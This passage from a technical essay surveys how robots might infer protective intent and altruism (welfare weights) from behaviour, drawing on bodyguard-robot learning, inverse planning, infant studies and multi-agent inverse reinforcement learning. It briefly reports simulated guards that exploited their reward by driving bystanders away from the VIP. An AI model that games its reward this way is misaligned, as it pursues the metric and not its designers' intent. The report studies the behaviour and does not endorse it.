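The inverse planning model, which follows *Help or Hinder*, does reasonably well on the two interactions it can represent and badly on the others. As with PHASE, the winning model had also generated the films. In one film, it gave a probability of about 60% that the robots were competing, though people recognised that they had nothing to do with each other.

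The extra categories matter for protection because a hired guard shields its client as part of an exchange. A program with only the categories "helping" and "hindering" would label the guard a helper and predict that it would keep helping after the client stopped paying.

### Where a protector should stand

None of these films could show one agent guarding another from a third, because each had only two agents. But the reward formula extends easily to guarding. If the protector's reward falls as the danger to the ward rises, the formula predicts where the protector should stand and when it should move.

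A protector that uses its body as a shield should stand on the line between the threat and the ward, and close to the ward. A body 60 centimetres wide blocks about 74 degrees of the ward's surroundings from half a metre away, but only 17 degrees from two metres. If a threat six metres from the ward walks a quarter of the way round it, the threat covers more than nine metres, while a guard half a metre from the ward needs to move only 80 centimetres to stay in line. Because a good guard may respond with a single sidestep, the robot should check whether the guard and the threat lie in the same direction from the ward, and give less weight to how far the guard walks.

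Engineers who design robot bodyguards have had to define good guarding precisely. Bhatia, Solmaz and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling the movement of robotic bodyguards for maximal physical protection*, wrote the movement rules by hand and compared them with rigid formations. Sheikh and Bölöni (2019), in *The Emergence of Complex Bodyguard Behavior Through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let simulated guards learn by trial and error to protect a VIP in a crowded mall. The threat from each bystander shrinks exponentially with distance from the VIP, and the threats combine as if they were independent chances of an attack:

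total threat = 1 − (1 − threat from first bystander) × (1 − threat from second bystander) × …

Suppose the threat falls by about 39% with each metre, and two bystanders are one and four metres from the VIP. Their threats are 0.61 and 0.14, which the formula combines into a total of 0.66. Moving the nearer bystander two metres further away would cut the total to 0.33, while moving the other one the same distance would cut it only to 0.63. The formula therefore rewards guards for covering the side where people are closest. After training, the three guards surrounded the VIP, moved with it and concentrated on that side. *Universal Policies to Learn Them All* (2019) describes similar behaviour, with learned guards placing themselves between a VIP and the bystanders.

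The guards also had to stay within a set range of distances from the VIP. In *Designing a Multi-Objective Reward Function for Creating Teams of Robotic Bodyguards* (2019), Sheikh and Bölöni trained some guards without this rule. These guards left the VIP and kept the threat low by "attacking" the crowd. The threat formula depends only on how far the bystanders are from the VIP, so driving them away works as well as standing in their path. An observer that recognised guarding only by position would miss these guards, although they were pursuing the VIP's safety as their reward defined it.

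A protector that is too far away to stand between an attacker and its target should head for a point where it can intercept the attacker. *Escape Regions of the Active Target Defense Differential Game* (2015) analyses a chase between an attacker, a fleeing target and a defender. If the attacker and defender are equally fast, they can reach any point on the line midway between them at the same moment. The defender can reach any point on its own side first, and it intercepts the attacker somewhere on that line. If the defender is twice as fast as the attacker and starts six metres away, the attacker can be first only to points inside a circle eight metres across. In *Active Target Defense Differential Game with a Fast Defender* (2015), the attacker picks a point on the edge of such a circle, the defender's best choice is to run to the same point, and the target runs away from it. This may take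 the defender away from the target, so a robot could wrongly conclude that the defender is abandoning it.

### Moving the threat

A jailer would also stand between C and a stranger if the stranger were near the exit, and a passer-by might be there by accident. The robot can tell these explanations apart by watching what G does when something else in the scene changes.

| Change in the scene | Protector | Jailer | Passer-by |
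|---|---|---|---|
| The threat moves to C's other side | Moves round to block it | Stays between C and the exit | Keeps to its route |
| C walks away from the threat, towards the exit | Lets C go or follows | Moves to stop C | Keeps to its route |
| The threat leaves | Stops guarding | Stays | Keeps to its route |

The robot should not create a danger to run this test. Most threats move by themselves, so it can wait for one to change direction.

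Suppose that each time the threat moves, G can go to the new shielding spot or stay put. Staying is worth 0 to anyone. With β = 1, moving is worth 2 to a protector and 0 to a passer-by. By the choice formula, a protector moves with probability e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88 and a passer-by with probability 0.5. Each move multiplies the odds in favour of a protector by 1.76. Three moves multiply them by about 5.5, which raises a prior of 50% to about 85%.

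If G then fails to respond to a fourth change, the probability drops to 57%, because a protector stays put only 12% of the time and a passer-by half the time, so one failure nearly cancels three successes. Each correct move is stronger evidence when G has more wrong moves available. With eight directions to choose from, all worth 0 except the one that leads to the shielding spot, a protector picks the right one about half the time and a passer-by one time in eight. Three correct moves then raise an even prior to nearly 99%. The threat must change direction each time, or the robot will count one movement three times.

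A hunter chasing the threat would also follow it around, but moving C would distinguish the two, since a protector stays within reach of C and a hunter has no reason to. Kidnappers are harder to rule out, because a kidnapper who keeps a rescuer away from a hostage stands in the same places as a bodyguard and moves when the rescuer moves. G would then pass the test without acting for C's sake. C's own behaviour is better evidence here. In the chase described above, the target runs away from the point where the attacker and the defender will meet, whereas a hostage who is free to move would run towards the rescuer.

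### Unlisted goals and clumsy agents

The test can only compare explanations on the robot's list. Most recognition programs choose from a short, fixed list, such as the four goals for the large agent in *Help or Hinder* or the sixteen in PHASE. If the list contains "protector" and "passer-by" but not "jailer", the robot will class a jailer who stays put as a passer-by.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studies how people guess an agent's goal when nobody gives them a list of possible goals. In one example, an unknown warrior joins a battle and might have come to kill the hero or to save him. If the warrior stops a stray arrow from hitting the hero, he is probably an ally. In the experiment, 100 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks and guessed what word it was spelling. Between 145 and 807 English words were possible, depending on the blocks.

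The researchers' program suggests words that would complete what the agent has built so far, then discards those that would make the agent's other moves wasteful. When the agent has built "ink", for example, the program may suggest "pink". If the agent then puts a T on top of the P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because the agent would have to take the T off. The program's guesses matched people's slightly more closely than those of a program that considered every possible word, with an overlap of 0.33 to 0.36 against 0.31. The match was closest when the program kept only two guesses at a time.

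Keeping so few guesses saves effort but makes first impressions hard to revise. After some misleading early moves, both the people and the program kept favouring "atom" and "custom" when the evidence no longer supported them. A robot that first saw G blocking a stranger might likewise keep favouring "protector". Guarding has few common alternative explanations, so the robot could include the jailer, the hunter and the hired guard among its guesses from the start.

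Errors also arise when the robot assumes that the agent it is watching plans well. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), an agent in a maze wanted a red gem behind two locked doors. It used its only key on the first door without collecting the others it would need, so it could never reach the gem. People could tell that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though they knew it would fail. The standard model, which allows for random slips but not for bad plans, lowered the probability that the agent wanted the red gem and raised the probability that it wanted a yellow one that needed no key. The same model failed with spelling mistakes. When an agent stacked the letters "paer", people guessed that it meant "pear", but the model gave a higher probability to "reap", which was fewer moves away.

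Alanqary and colleagues built a model in which agents plan only a few steps ahead, sometimes confuse their goals and occasionally do something they did not intend. The model's inferences correlated with people's judgements at about 0.87 in both experiments. But when the only mistakes were unintended actions, simpler models did slightly better.

Sheikh and Bölöni (2018), in *Emergence of Scenario-Appropriate Collaborative Behaviors for Teams of Robotic Bodyguards*, trained teams of robots to protect a VIP in one setting and tested them in others. Guards trained on a red carpet, where one unruly bystander tries to reach the VIP, reduced the threat there to zero. On a crowded street, they left more than eight times as much threat as guards trained on the street. They had the same goal in both places but had not learned how to achieve it on the street.

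The robot can allow for this in the moved-threat test. Suppose a protector fails to notice the threat's movement 30% of the time and then behaves like a passer-by. Three moves raise an even prior to 78% instead of 85%. If G then misses the fourth change, the probability falls to 63% instead of 57%. Allowing for mistakes weakens the evidence from both successes and failures. If the robot allows for too many mistakes, it can explain away anything G does, including a jailer's refusal to move.

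### Acting on the inference

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can recognise what others want or believe and act on it. In a simulated house, two to four agents, each controlled by a language model, complete household tasks together. Each agent has different information, can enter only certain rooms and can send only a few messages. The researchers kept a task only if agents could complete it when they shared all their information. After each attempt, they asked every agent what the others knew, such as what state a partner thought the fridge was in.

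The researchers tested seven leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-Pro, three times on each task. No model completed any hard task all three times. The models correctly answered 45% of the questions about what their partners knew. The researchers examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination. Some agents sent a crucial fact only after their partner had acted on a wrong guess, and others asked a partner to do something in a room the partner could not enter.

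The zero makes the results look worse than the averages do. Individual attempts succeeded 3% to 8% of the time, so three successes in a row would be very unlikely. Three of the models also had incomplete runs, and their missing attempts counted as failures.

The gap between answering and acting also depends on which tasks the researchers used. They generated the hard tasks mainly from examples that a group of then-current models had failed to complete, and that group included GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v3.2, two of the seven models tested. On the standard tasks, the two Gemini models did better at acting (39% and 42.5%) than at answering questions (27.5% each), and GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both. The hard tasks show that a model can correctly answer questions about its partner's beliefs and still fail to act on them, but the way they were generated made this result more likely. Developers have released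 stronger models since the study appeared in May 2026.

A household helper also has to judge when to leave people alone. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) puts a simulated robot in a home with people who sometimes have unstated goals or false beliefs about where things are. In one scene, a man is wrong about where the apple is. The robot should wait until his mistake stops him from finding it, then fetch it from the refrigerator.

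Most of the models tested rarely intervened. GPT-5.4 stepped in at the right time in 10.6% of the episodes that called for help and correctly stayed out of 99.5% of those that did not. OneThinker never intervened, so it had a perfect score for restraint and averaged 50% across the two measures. The average is therefore a poor measure of whether a robot is useful. GPT-5.4 completed the task in 3.8% of episodes.

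The researchers' own system, MindClaw, intervened at the right time in a little over a third of the episodes that called for help and completed 14.4% of tasks. It keeps a table of where each object is and where each person believes it is. When the researchers removed the table, task completion fell to zero. A similar table would help a robot interpret G's behaviour, because a protector that has not seen the threat move has no reason to move with it.

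## People judging how much a helper cares from what the help cost

A robot that has recognised G's movement as protection still does not know how much G cares about C, because a guard who spares a moment and one who risks its life may take exactly the same step sideways. To judge how much G cares, the robot also needs to know what G gave up or risked by moving.

An agent with a welfare weight of λ helps when λ times the benefit to the other is at least its own loss. If G loses 10 to spare C a loss of 20, its λ is at least 10/20, or 0.5. If G would later have to lose 18 to spare C the same loss and declines, its λ is below 18/20, or 0.9. A consistent G therefore has a λ between 0.5 and 0.9. If G sometimes makes mistakes, a λ of 0.45 is unlikely instead of impossible.

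Seeing G help again at a cost of 2 would add nothing, because any λ above 0.1 predicts it. Seeing G face a cost of 14 would halve the remaining range of λ, whatever G did. Schlingloff-Nemecz, Quillien and Ruggeri (2026), in *Children seek out observations that can reveal a partner's generosity*, give the example of a new colleague who would surely lend a euro for the vending machine and surely refuse to take over a month of someone's work. Seeing whether she would stay an hour late to help would be more informative. They let 97 children aged 6 to 12 choose which of a partner's decisions to look at. The children broadly favoured those that would reveal most about the partner's generosity, though they gave too little weight to what they already knew.

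A refusal is consistent with many values of λ, just as a rescue is. Qi and colleagues say that someone who keeps their coat on a cold night may value their own warmth slightly more than another person's, or may want the other person to freeze. We can learn much more from one choice if the agent has many options instead of two. Qi and colleagues measure λ with a slider that changes two payoffs together. At position 0 the player gets 70 and the other person 50, and at position 1 the player gets 58.75 and the other person 72.5. Each further step lowers the player's payoff by more than the last and raises the other person's by a constant amount, so a player who follows the formula stops at the position equal to their λ. By the same reasoning, if G could have stopped anywhere between safety and the danger, and each step forward added more risk than the last, we can learn more about its λ from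 where it stopped than from the fact that it went.

G's rescue had a cost even though G walked away unhurt, because what matters is the risk G faced when it chose, and a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 counts as a cost of 10. Even young children seem to treat danger this way. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, found that infants expected an agent to prefer the goal it had worked harder to reach. Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Ground*, showed an agent making identical, successful jumps over trenches of different depths, so the effort stayed constant and only the danger varied. Thirteen-month-olds looked longer when the agent later chose the goal for which it had risked the shallower fall (24.6 seconds, against 21.5 for the other goal). Ten-month-olds did not succeed consistently at such tasks, so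 sensitivity to danger may develop later than sensitivity to effort.

### Predicting a partner from two choices

In *Rational inferences about social valuation*, Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides (2023) tested how well adults make such estimates from very little evidence. Participants met ten partners they knew were computer-generated and imagined each was an acquaintance. In every round, the partner either took a sum of imaginary money or let the participant have a different sum. After seeing two of a partner's decisions, participants rated how angry and how grateful they felt, then judged how likely the partner was to let them have the money in five further rounds.

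Five partners gave both times and five took both times. The researchers matched the totals and varied only the individual trade-offs. Each giver handed over $125 at a net cost of $14 (an adding error left one of them $2 short), and each taker gained $60 and cost the participant $35. The table shows the more revealing choice for four of the partners, the limit it sets on a consistent partner's λ, and the estimate from the researchers' Bayesian model.

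| Partner | More revealing choice | Limit on λ | Model's estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gave up $29 so that the participant got $29 | Above 1 | 1.53 |
| E | Gave up $5 so that the participant got $35 | Above 0.14 | 1.04 |
| F | Took $10 instead of letting the participant have $6 | Below 1.67 | 0.36 |
| J | Took $1 instead of letting the participant have $35 | Below 0.03 | −0.49 |

A's other choice spared it a loss of $15, which is how its total cost came out the same as E's.

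The estimates lie well inside the limits because the model also had a prior. This prior came from the second study, where participants' predictions about acquaintances they had not yet observed implied an average λ of 0.55 with a wide spread. J's choice shows only that J's λ is below 0.03, and −0.49 is the middle of the part of the prior below that limit. The prior should be lower for strangers, because a robot that used this one would start by greatly overestimating how much they care. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, found that most people weight their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's, which corresponds to a λ of around 0.11.

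People's average predictions correlated with the model's at 0.978 in the first study, with 63 participants, and at 0.988 in the second, with 67. The researchers had excluded about a third of those they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks. Correlations this high are less impressive than they look, since anyone would expect a partner who gave twice to give again, and to give more readily when giving costs less. Participants also distinguished between partners who had brought them the same total, which is a better test of the model. The model's estimates of λ still predicted their answers after the researchers controlled for whether the partner had given or taken.

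Anger followed the same pattern. Participants were angrier at J than at F, though both had deprived them of $35. Quillien and colleagues illustrate the difference with a woman who grabs someone's scarf. The owner will be angrier if she uses it to wipe tomato juice off her face than if she uses it to stop her child's bleeding, although the scarf is equally ruined. Gratitude depended mainly on whether the partner had given at all, perhaps because more than half the ratings for generous partners were at the top of the scale.

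Other evidence suggests that people care more about sacrifice than about results. In three studies, Erlandsson, Wingren and Andersson (2020), in *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers*, varied ten short stories about helpers. Increasing the amount of help by 500% hardly changed what readers thought of the helper, but readers thought less of a helper who had sacrificed nothing.

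An observer could instead keep a running total of the benefits each partner has provided. That total can mislead, because a friend who was too ill to help last week may help next week. *Understanding the representation and dynamics of welfare tradeoff ratios*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California San Diego, found in evolutionary simulations that inferring λ is worthwhile only if the partners stay the same and the payoffs vary. A household robot meets both conditions, so it has more reason to estimate λ than a robot that passes thousands of strangers in a railway station.

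### When the giver's means are hidden

Quillien and colleagues told participants exactly what each partner had given up, which observers of real help seldom know. In *When giving more makes you look worse*, Horner, Btesh and colleagues (2026) studied what people infer when they can see a gift but may not see how much the giver had.

Each of the 129 participants saw 24 fictional givers. A raffle machine with ten balls determined whether a giver received $20 or $100. For half the participants, eight of the balls were worth $20, and for the other half, eight were worth $100. Sometimes participants saw which ball the giver had drawn, and sometimes they saw only a grey ball. They then learned how many dollars the giver had shared with them and rated, from 1 to 7, how much the giver cared about them.

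The researchers' model gives the giver this utility, where E is the money the giver received and a is the amount shared:

utility = f(E − a) + λ × f(a)

The function f is roughly a logarithm, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If f is a pure logarithm and the giver is perfectly consistent, the best gift satisfies λ = a / (E − a). Someone who shares $15 out of $20 has a λ of 3, while someone who shares $15 out of $100 has a λ of about 0.18. Giving everything implies an infinite λ, which is one reason the researchers added a small correction to the logarithm.

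When the purse is hidden, the model calculates how probable the gift would be for each combination of λ and E, multiplies that by the combination's prior probability, and adds the results over the two possible values of E. This last step, called marginalising, gives a probability for each λ that accounts for uncertainty about the purse.

Each giver had either $20 or $100. When participants could not see which, a $20 gift might be everything the giver had or only a fifth of it, but a $25 gift had to come from someone who had $100 and kept three quarters of it. The model therefore predicts that the $25 gift will look less caring than the $20 gift, and participants rated them that way. When participants could see how much the giver had, their ratings rose with every increase in the gift. When they could not, their ratings for small gifts fell between those for givers known to have $20 and givers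 known to have $100, as expected if they averaged over the two possibilities.

Across the 48 combinations of gift, purse and raffle, the model's predictions correlated with average ratings at 0.96. Two simpler models, in which apparent care rises with the size of the gift, fitted much worse. The fit is weaker evidence than Quillien and colleagues' result in one respect, because Horner and colleagues estimated five parameters, plus the six cut-off points between steps on the scale, from the same ratings that the model had to match. They also switched to the logarithm after seeing the data. One of the parameters, the average λ that people supposedly expect, came out at −0.55, which would mean that people expect strangers to pay to harm them. The researchers suspect a quirk of the fitting, and the model did almost as well when they forced the value to be positive. The model's estimates are therefore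 a poor guide to anyone's actual λ, but the drop from $20 to $25 does not depend on them.

The design may have made the drop slightly larger. Givers with $100 shared 0, 15, 25, 50, 75 or 100 dollars, so a gift of exactly $20 always came from someone with $20. A participant who noticed this would have had a better reason to admire the gift, though few probably spotted the pattern in 24 shuffled cases. Horner and colleagues also stress that the effect depends on there being only two possible purses. If givers could have had any amount between $20 and $100, a gift of $25 would have revealed little more about their wealth than a gift of $20.

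Participants' one clear mistake was neglecting the base rate, meaning how common each purse was. The chance of a $100 purse was 0.2 for one group and 0.8 for the other, but the ratings fitted best if people had treated them as 0.41 and 0.61. The two groups' ratings of givers with hidden purses did not differ reliably.

### Guards with and without armour

None of these experiments involved protection, but I infer that the same reasoning applies, with armour in place of wealth. The figures below are illustrative. An armoured guard who steps in front of C risks little, so the act shows only that its λ is above some low value. An exposed guard who does the same shows more concern. An observer who cannot tell whether the guard was armoured has to average over both possibilities.

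Suppose that stepping in saves C from losing 10. An armoured guard loses 1 by stepping in, and an exposed guard loses 6. Half of all guards care strongly about C (λ = 0.8) and half care weakly (λ = 0.2). By the choice formula with β = 1, an armoured guard steps in almost always if it cares strongly and 73% of the time if it cares weakly. An exposed guard steps in 88% of the time if it cares strongly and about 2% of the time if it cares weakly.

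| What the robot knows about a guard that stepped in | Probability that it cares strongly |
|---|---|
| It wears armour | 58% |
| It has no armour | 98% |
| Half of such guards wear armour | 72% |
| Eight in ten wear armour | 62% |
| Two in ten wear armour | 85% |

If half the guards wear armour, and an observer can't tell whether a rescuer is wearing any, the probability that the rescuer cares is 72%. This is below 78%, the midpoint between 58% for an armoured guard and 98% for an unarmoured one. Armoured guards step in more often, so the rescue raises the probability that this guard is wearing armour from 50% to 66%. An observer who forgot this would give the guard too much credit.

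A robot that neglected base rates as much as Horner and colleagues' participants did would overrate guards in a well-equipped unit, answering 68% instead of 62%, and underrate guards in a poorly equipped one, answering 75% instead of 85%.

Rescues have a counterpart to the $25 gift. A rescuer who stays in a burning room for ten minutes must have protective clothing, while one who dashes in for ten seconds may have none, so the longer rescue could reasonably count as weaker evidence of care. Horner and colleagues suggest that people who want to appear generous might sometimes do better to give less. By the same reasoning, a guard would appear more devoted if it hid its armour.

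### Being close and caring

Observers also infer relationships from interactions other than helping. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) studied how people infer a relationship from what two people are comfortable doing. In one of their stories, two people at a food truck can bite from the same burrito, fetch a knife to divide it, or walk away. Most observers would guess that a pair who bite from the same burrito are partners or close friends.

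The model treats the pair as a single planner and gives each joint action this utility, leaving out the weights on the three terms:

utility = desire × how far the action meets the goal − effort − risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk here means how much the action exposes two people to each other, for instance through saliva, touch or private information. Intimacy runs from 0 for a very formal relationship to 1 for a very close one, and γ sets how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy rises. If γ is 1, an action with a risk of 0.8 causes a discomfort of 0.8 between new acquaintances with an intimacy of 0, but only 0.08 between a couple with an intimacy of 0.9.

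In six experiments with 1,554 people in the United States, Chen and colleagues told participants some facts about a pair in a story, such as how close or how hungry they were, and asked them to judge others. Participants thought that two people who bit from the same burrito were close, but less so if the two were very hungry or the nearest knife was far away. They also inferred a stronger desire for the food when the pair were formal colleagues, who would have had to overcome more discomfort to share it. The same pattern appeared in stories about lending a lip balm, sharing a sleeping bag and handing over an unlocked phone.

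The model's predictions correlated with people's average changes of opinion at 0.987 to 0.991. As built, the model could not infer relationships without discomfort, so comparing it with a version that contained only discomfort is more informative. That version correctly predicted that risky sharing suggests closeness, but not that hunger or a distant knife weakens the evidence. After seeing where the model had gone wrong, the researchers adjusted it to give more weight to the alternatives most relevant to the question when the observed action was surprising.

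Chen and colleagues distinguish intimacy from valuing another person's welfare. Coworkers or members of the same political party may be strongly invested in one another's success and still keep a formal distance. Similarly, a bodyguard may have a high λ for a client but never share a cup with them. In Chen and colleagues' account, λ describes how much weight one person's decisions give to another's welfare, whereas intimacy is something both people know about their relationship and can rely on when they act together.

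The two tend to go together. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which people reported being more comfortable sharing cups and utensils with partners they valued more. This might be because a valued partner is worth the risk of infection, or because people who value each other are more often close. The researchers suggest their model could be used to find out, but they have not yet done this. None of the six experiments asked participants how much the characters valued each other's welfare, so the case for separating the two rests on argument and examples.

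A robot watching G and C needs different evidence to judge how close they are and how much G would sacrifice for C. If they drink from one bottle when there are two on the table, they are probably close, but the robot learns little about what G would sacrifice. If G carries an unconscious C out of a fire, the robot learns almost nothing about closeness from the bodily contact, because G could not have saved C without it. It does learn something about G's λ from the danger G accepted.

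### Supplying the actions not taken

These inferences all depend on what else the actor could have done. In earlier models, the experimenter usually supplied a fixed list of options. Chen and colleagues used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to write the list. Given the story, the observed action and the question put to participants, it proposed other things the pair might have done, usually two to four. In a separate step, it rated how well each action met the goal and how much effort and risk it involved. The inverse planning model then used those ratings to make the inferences. The researchers repeated the process 20 times for each version of a story because the lists varied from run to run.

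This makes it possible to apply inverse planning to ordinary situations that nobody has turned into a grid or a payoff table. But the researchers did not check whether people think of the same alternatives. The language model, like the participants, also came from the United States, and what counts as risky to share varies between cultures. The lists of alternatives also depend on the action observed, so they are an observer's guess and may differ from the options the pair really had.

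*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when a robot learns what a person wants from their choices but is mistaken about the options they had. Some mistakes do little harm, but in the worst case the robot believes that the person made the worst available choice and becomes more confident in the opposite of what they want. Suppose G throws C to the ground and lies on top of C. If C could have run to safety, this was among the worst things G could have done, and the robot should infer a negative λ. If something was about to explode and there was no time to run, it was the best thing G could have done.

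### Whose cost, and who bears it

The cost in the formula is the cost as the helper saw it, and others may see it differently. In *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?*, people rated the same imagined episodes of help as both helper and recipient. They rated the help as less difficult for the helper when they imagined giving it (2.32) than when they imagined receiving it (2.86). The study attributes the gap to manners, since givers are supposed to play down what they did and receivers to emphasise it. A robot would therefore tend to overestimate G's λ if it relied on C's account of the rescue, and to underestimate it if it relied on G's.

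It also matters who bears the cost. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested AI models as helpers. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 monitored a conversation in which one AI agent was abusing another, and the researchers told it how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it stepped in. In the three of six conversations where cost made a difference, Claude always intervened when the number was below three, and less often as the number rose towards 200. The cost fell on other conversations and not on Claude, so the pattern indicates how Claude weighed one agent's treatment against its other monitoring work. It doesn't measure λ, because it sets no limit on how Claude weighed that agent against itself.

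In another test, Claude could give up resources to a second AI agent. It did so 51% of the time when the agent was GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, and 15% of the time when it was Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. Costs and benefits were the same in both cases, so an observer who estimated Claude's λ from how it treated one agent would have badly mispredicted how it treated the other. Cassel and colleagues add that the helping might come from a general aversion to signs of distress or from copying human manners, without any concern for the recipient.

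The robot may also learn about a protector's means only later. In the armour example, if it had assumed that G was unprotected, it would have put the probability of strong concern at 98% after the rescue. If it then discovers a vest under G's coat, it should lower that probability to 58%. To do this, it needs a record of what G did and how much risk it assumed G was taking, so storing only its latest estimate of λ is not enough.

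## An algorithm that separates altruism from self-interest by changing an agent's partners

The estimates of λ so far required knowing what the helper lost and the other party gained from an act. A robot watching G and C usually knows neither. G may stand between C and a dog because it cares about C or because it likes standing there, and as long as C is G's only partner, both motives can produce the same movements. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards an agent is pursuing from records of its behaviour. They prove that an observer can separate the two motives by watching the same agents with different partners, and test algorithms that do so.

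In their model, n agents act together, and the total reward of agent i is

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (average of the other agents' r)

The term rᵢ is the agent's intrinsic reward, which it would pursue if it were indifferent to everyone else. The agents are in pure conflict when every λ is −1, because their total rewards add up to zero, and they cooperate fully when every λ is n − 1, because they all have the same total reward.

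The model makes three simplifying assumptions. Agents know each other's intrinsic rewards, which is plausible for colleagues but not for strangers. An agent's intrinsic reward depends only on its own action and the current situation, so G can help C only by changing C's situation. Finally, an agent has the same λ towards everyone, which rules out the loyalty to particular partners that infants seem to expect of helpers. Villin and Dimitrakakis write that they made this last assumption for simplicity and that it could be relaxed.

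### A gateway, a dog and a third agent

A small example with made-up figures shows why partners matter. G often stands in a garden gateway when a stray dog comes by, which keeps the dog out. C is afraid of dogs and would lose 4 if it got in. The gateway is also shady. G may have a λ of 0.25 and no interest in shade, or a λ of 0 and a liking for shade worth 1. Standing there is worth 1 to G in both cases, and in every mixture that satisfies

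r + 4λ = 1

Under each of these explanations, the choice formula with β = 1 gives G a 73% chance of blocking the dog, so further visits by the dog would not help an observer choose between them.

Now suppose D takes C's place. D likes dogs and would gain 2 if this one got in, so standing in the gateway is worth r − 2λ to G. G still stands there 73% of the time if it only likes the shade, but 38% of the time if it only cares about others. If the dog comes ten times and G blocks it four times, the odds that G cares about others, rather than just liking the shade, rise about 11-fold. With enough visits, the observer could measure what standing there is worth to G with each partner and solve the two equations for r and λ. If D feared dogs as much as C does, the two equations would be the same and the observer couldn't separate r from λ.

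The observer also has to find out what C and D want, and their behaviour is ambiguous too. C may shut the gate because it fears the dog or because it thinks its companion does. Once the observer has also watched C and D together, without G, it has seen each of the three agents with two different partners.

Now suppose that G is loyal, with a λ of 0.25 towards C, a λ of 0 towards D, and no interest in shade. With D, G has no reason to block the dog or let it in, so it stands in the gateway half the time. An observer who assumes a single λ would wrongly conclude that G has a λ of about 0.17 towards everyone and a mild liking for shade. Giving G a separate λ for each partner does not solve the problem, because each new partner then adds one unknown as well as one equation. The observer would need to see G with C when C has less at stake, for instance after someone has muzzled the dog.

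### What one group leaves open

The general result covers longer interactions, in which each action changes the situation the agents face next. Villin and Dimitrakakis describe these as Markov games, which are Markov decision processes with several agents. They assume the agents have reached a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent follows the choice formula, counts future rewards as well as immediate ones, and responds to how the others actually behave. They also assume the observer knows β and has seen enough to know how often each agent takes each action in each situation.

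Even if the observer knows every λ as well, one group is not enough to recover the intrinsic rewards. The observer could replace an agent's reward r with

r + γ × (expected φ of the next situation) − φ of the current situation

without changing anyone's behaviour. Here φ gives an arbitrary number to each situation, and γ, which is between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. The formula pays the agent φ for arriving in a situation and takes it back when the agent leaves. The payments cancel along any path, apart from an amount fixed by the starting point, so the agent's preferences between actions stay the same. An observer therefore can't tell whether G values being in the gateway or values something that being there leads to.

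Changing the partners helps because the next situation depends on their actions as well as G's. Changes to G's reward that cancel out when it is with C will generally not cancel out when it is with D. If an agent appears in two sufficiently different groups, and the observer knows every λ, the observer can work out the agent's intrinsic reward up to a shift that depends on the situation but not on the action. If every agent appears in two such groups, that shift is a constant, which doesn't matter because adding 5 to the reward of everything an agent can do does not change what it prefers.

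The main theorem is that the same condition is enough for an observer who does not know the λs to recover every λ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. This takes as few as three groups and only one more agent than each group contains.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove this by showing that a wrong λ cannot fit G's behaviour in every group. An error in G's λ adds a false term to G's reward, equal to the error times the average reward of G's partners. No single adjustment to G's intrinsic reward can cancel this term, because it differs between groups. Rescaling the partners' rewards fails too, because it would change how the partners should behave in their other groups. They assume that the partners' rewards vary from one situation to another. If nobody around G wanted anything that G could affect, any λ would fit its behaviour.

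To check whether the groups are "sufficiently different", the observer builds a matrix that lists, for each group, the chances of moving from one situation to another after each of the agent's actions, given how its partners behave. With |S| possible situations, the matrix must have rank 2|S| − 1, the highest possible. In effect, the partners must act differently, not merely be different individuals.

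Other papers aim for less than identifying the true rewards. When a similar rank condition fails, the algorithm in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) returns the whole set of rewards that fit. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) proposes finding a reward that preserves agents' best responses to each other, and *MA-UITD* (2026) describes a method that picks one representative reward without claiming it is the true one. For an observer who has seen G only with C, the answers that fit have a λ anywhere from 0 to 0.25, if neither r nor λ is negative. They all predict G's behaviour around C equally well, but their predictions for D range from 38% to 73%.

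The theorem also assumes that β is the same for all agents. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the choice formula's predictions unchanged, so *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which estimates rewards and consistency together, has to fix the overall size of the rewards in advance. Differences in β between agents could also distort the estimate of λ. If fear makes C act erratically, C will seem to care little whether the dog gets in. An observer who assumes that C is as consistent as G would then think that G went to trouble for something C barely cared about, and would overestimate G's λ.

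### Estimating λ from limited records

Villin and Dimitrakakis propose two Bayesian methods for observers with a limited number of records. The direct method takes a candidate set of rewards and λs, computes how agents with those motives would behave in equilibrium, and scores the candidate by how probable it makes the observed actions. This is slow because it requires computing a new equilibrium for each candidate.

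The two-step method starts by estimating each group's policies, meaning the probability of each action in each situation, without any theory of motives. It then scores each candidate by how close those policies come to a sensible response:

score = prior × exp(−c × gap)

The number c sets how strictly the method assumes that the agents behave sensibly. One version of the gap measures how much any agent could gain by switching to its best policy. The policy stability gap measures how far each agent's choices differ from those that the choice formula would give if the others carried on as before. It takes much less computation because it doesn't require finding any agent's best policy. Both methods average over a range of values of β instead of assuming one.

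The researchers tested the methods on randomly generated games with three players, 512 situations and five actions. Each agent's λ was a random number between −5 and 5. Four agents made four possible groups of three, and every method received 200 records of 1,000 steps. The table gives each method's error in estimating the λs, where 1 is as bad as random guessing, and its computing time, using all four groups where the method could. MAMQL and MAAIRL are earlier algorithms that learn from a single group.

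| Method | Error with four groups | Error with one group | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
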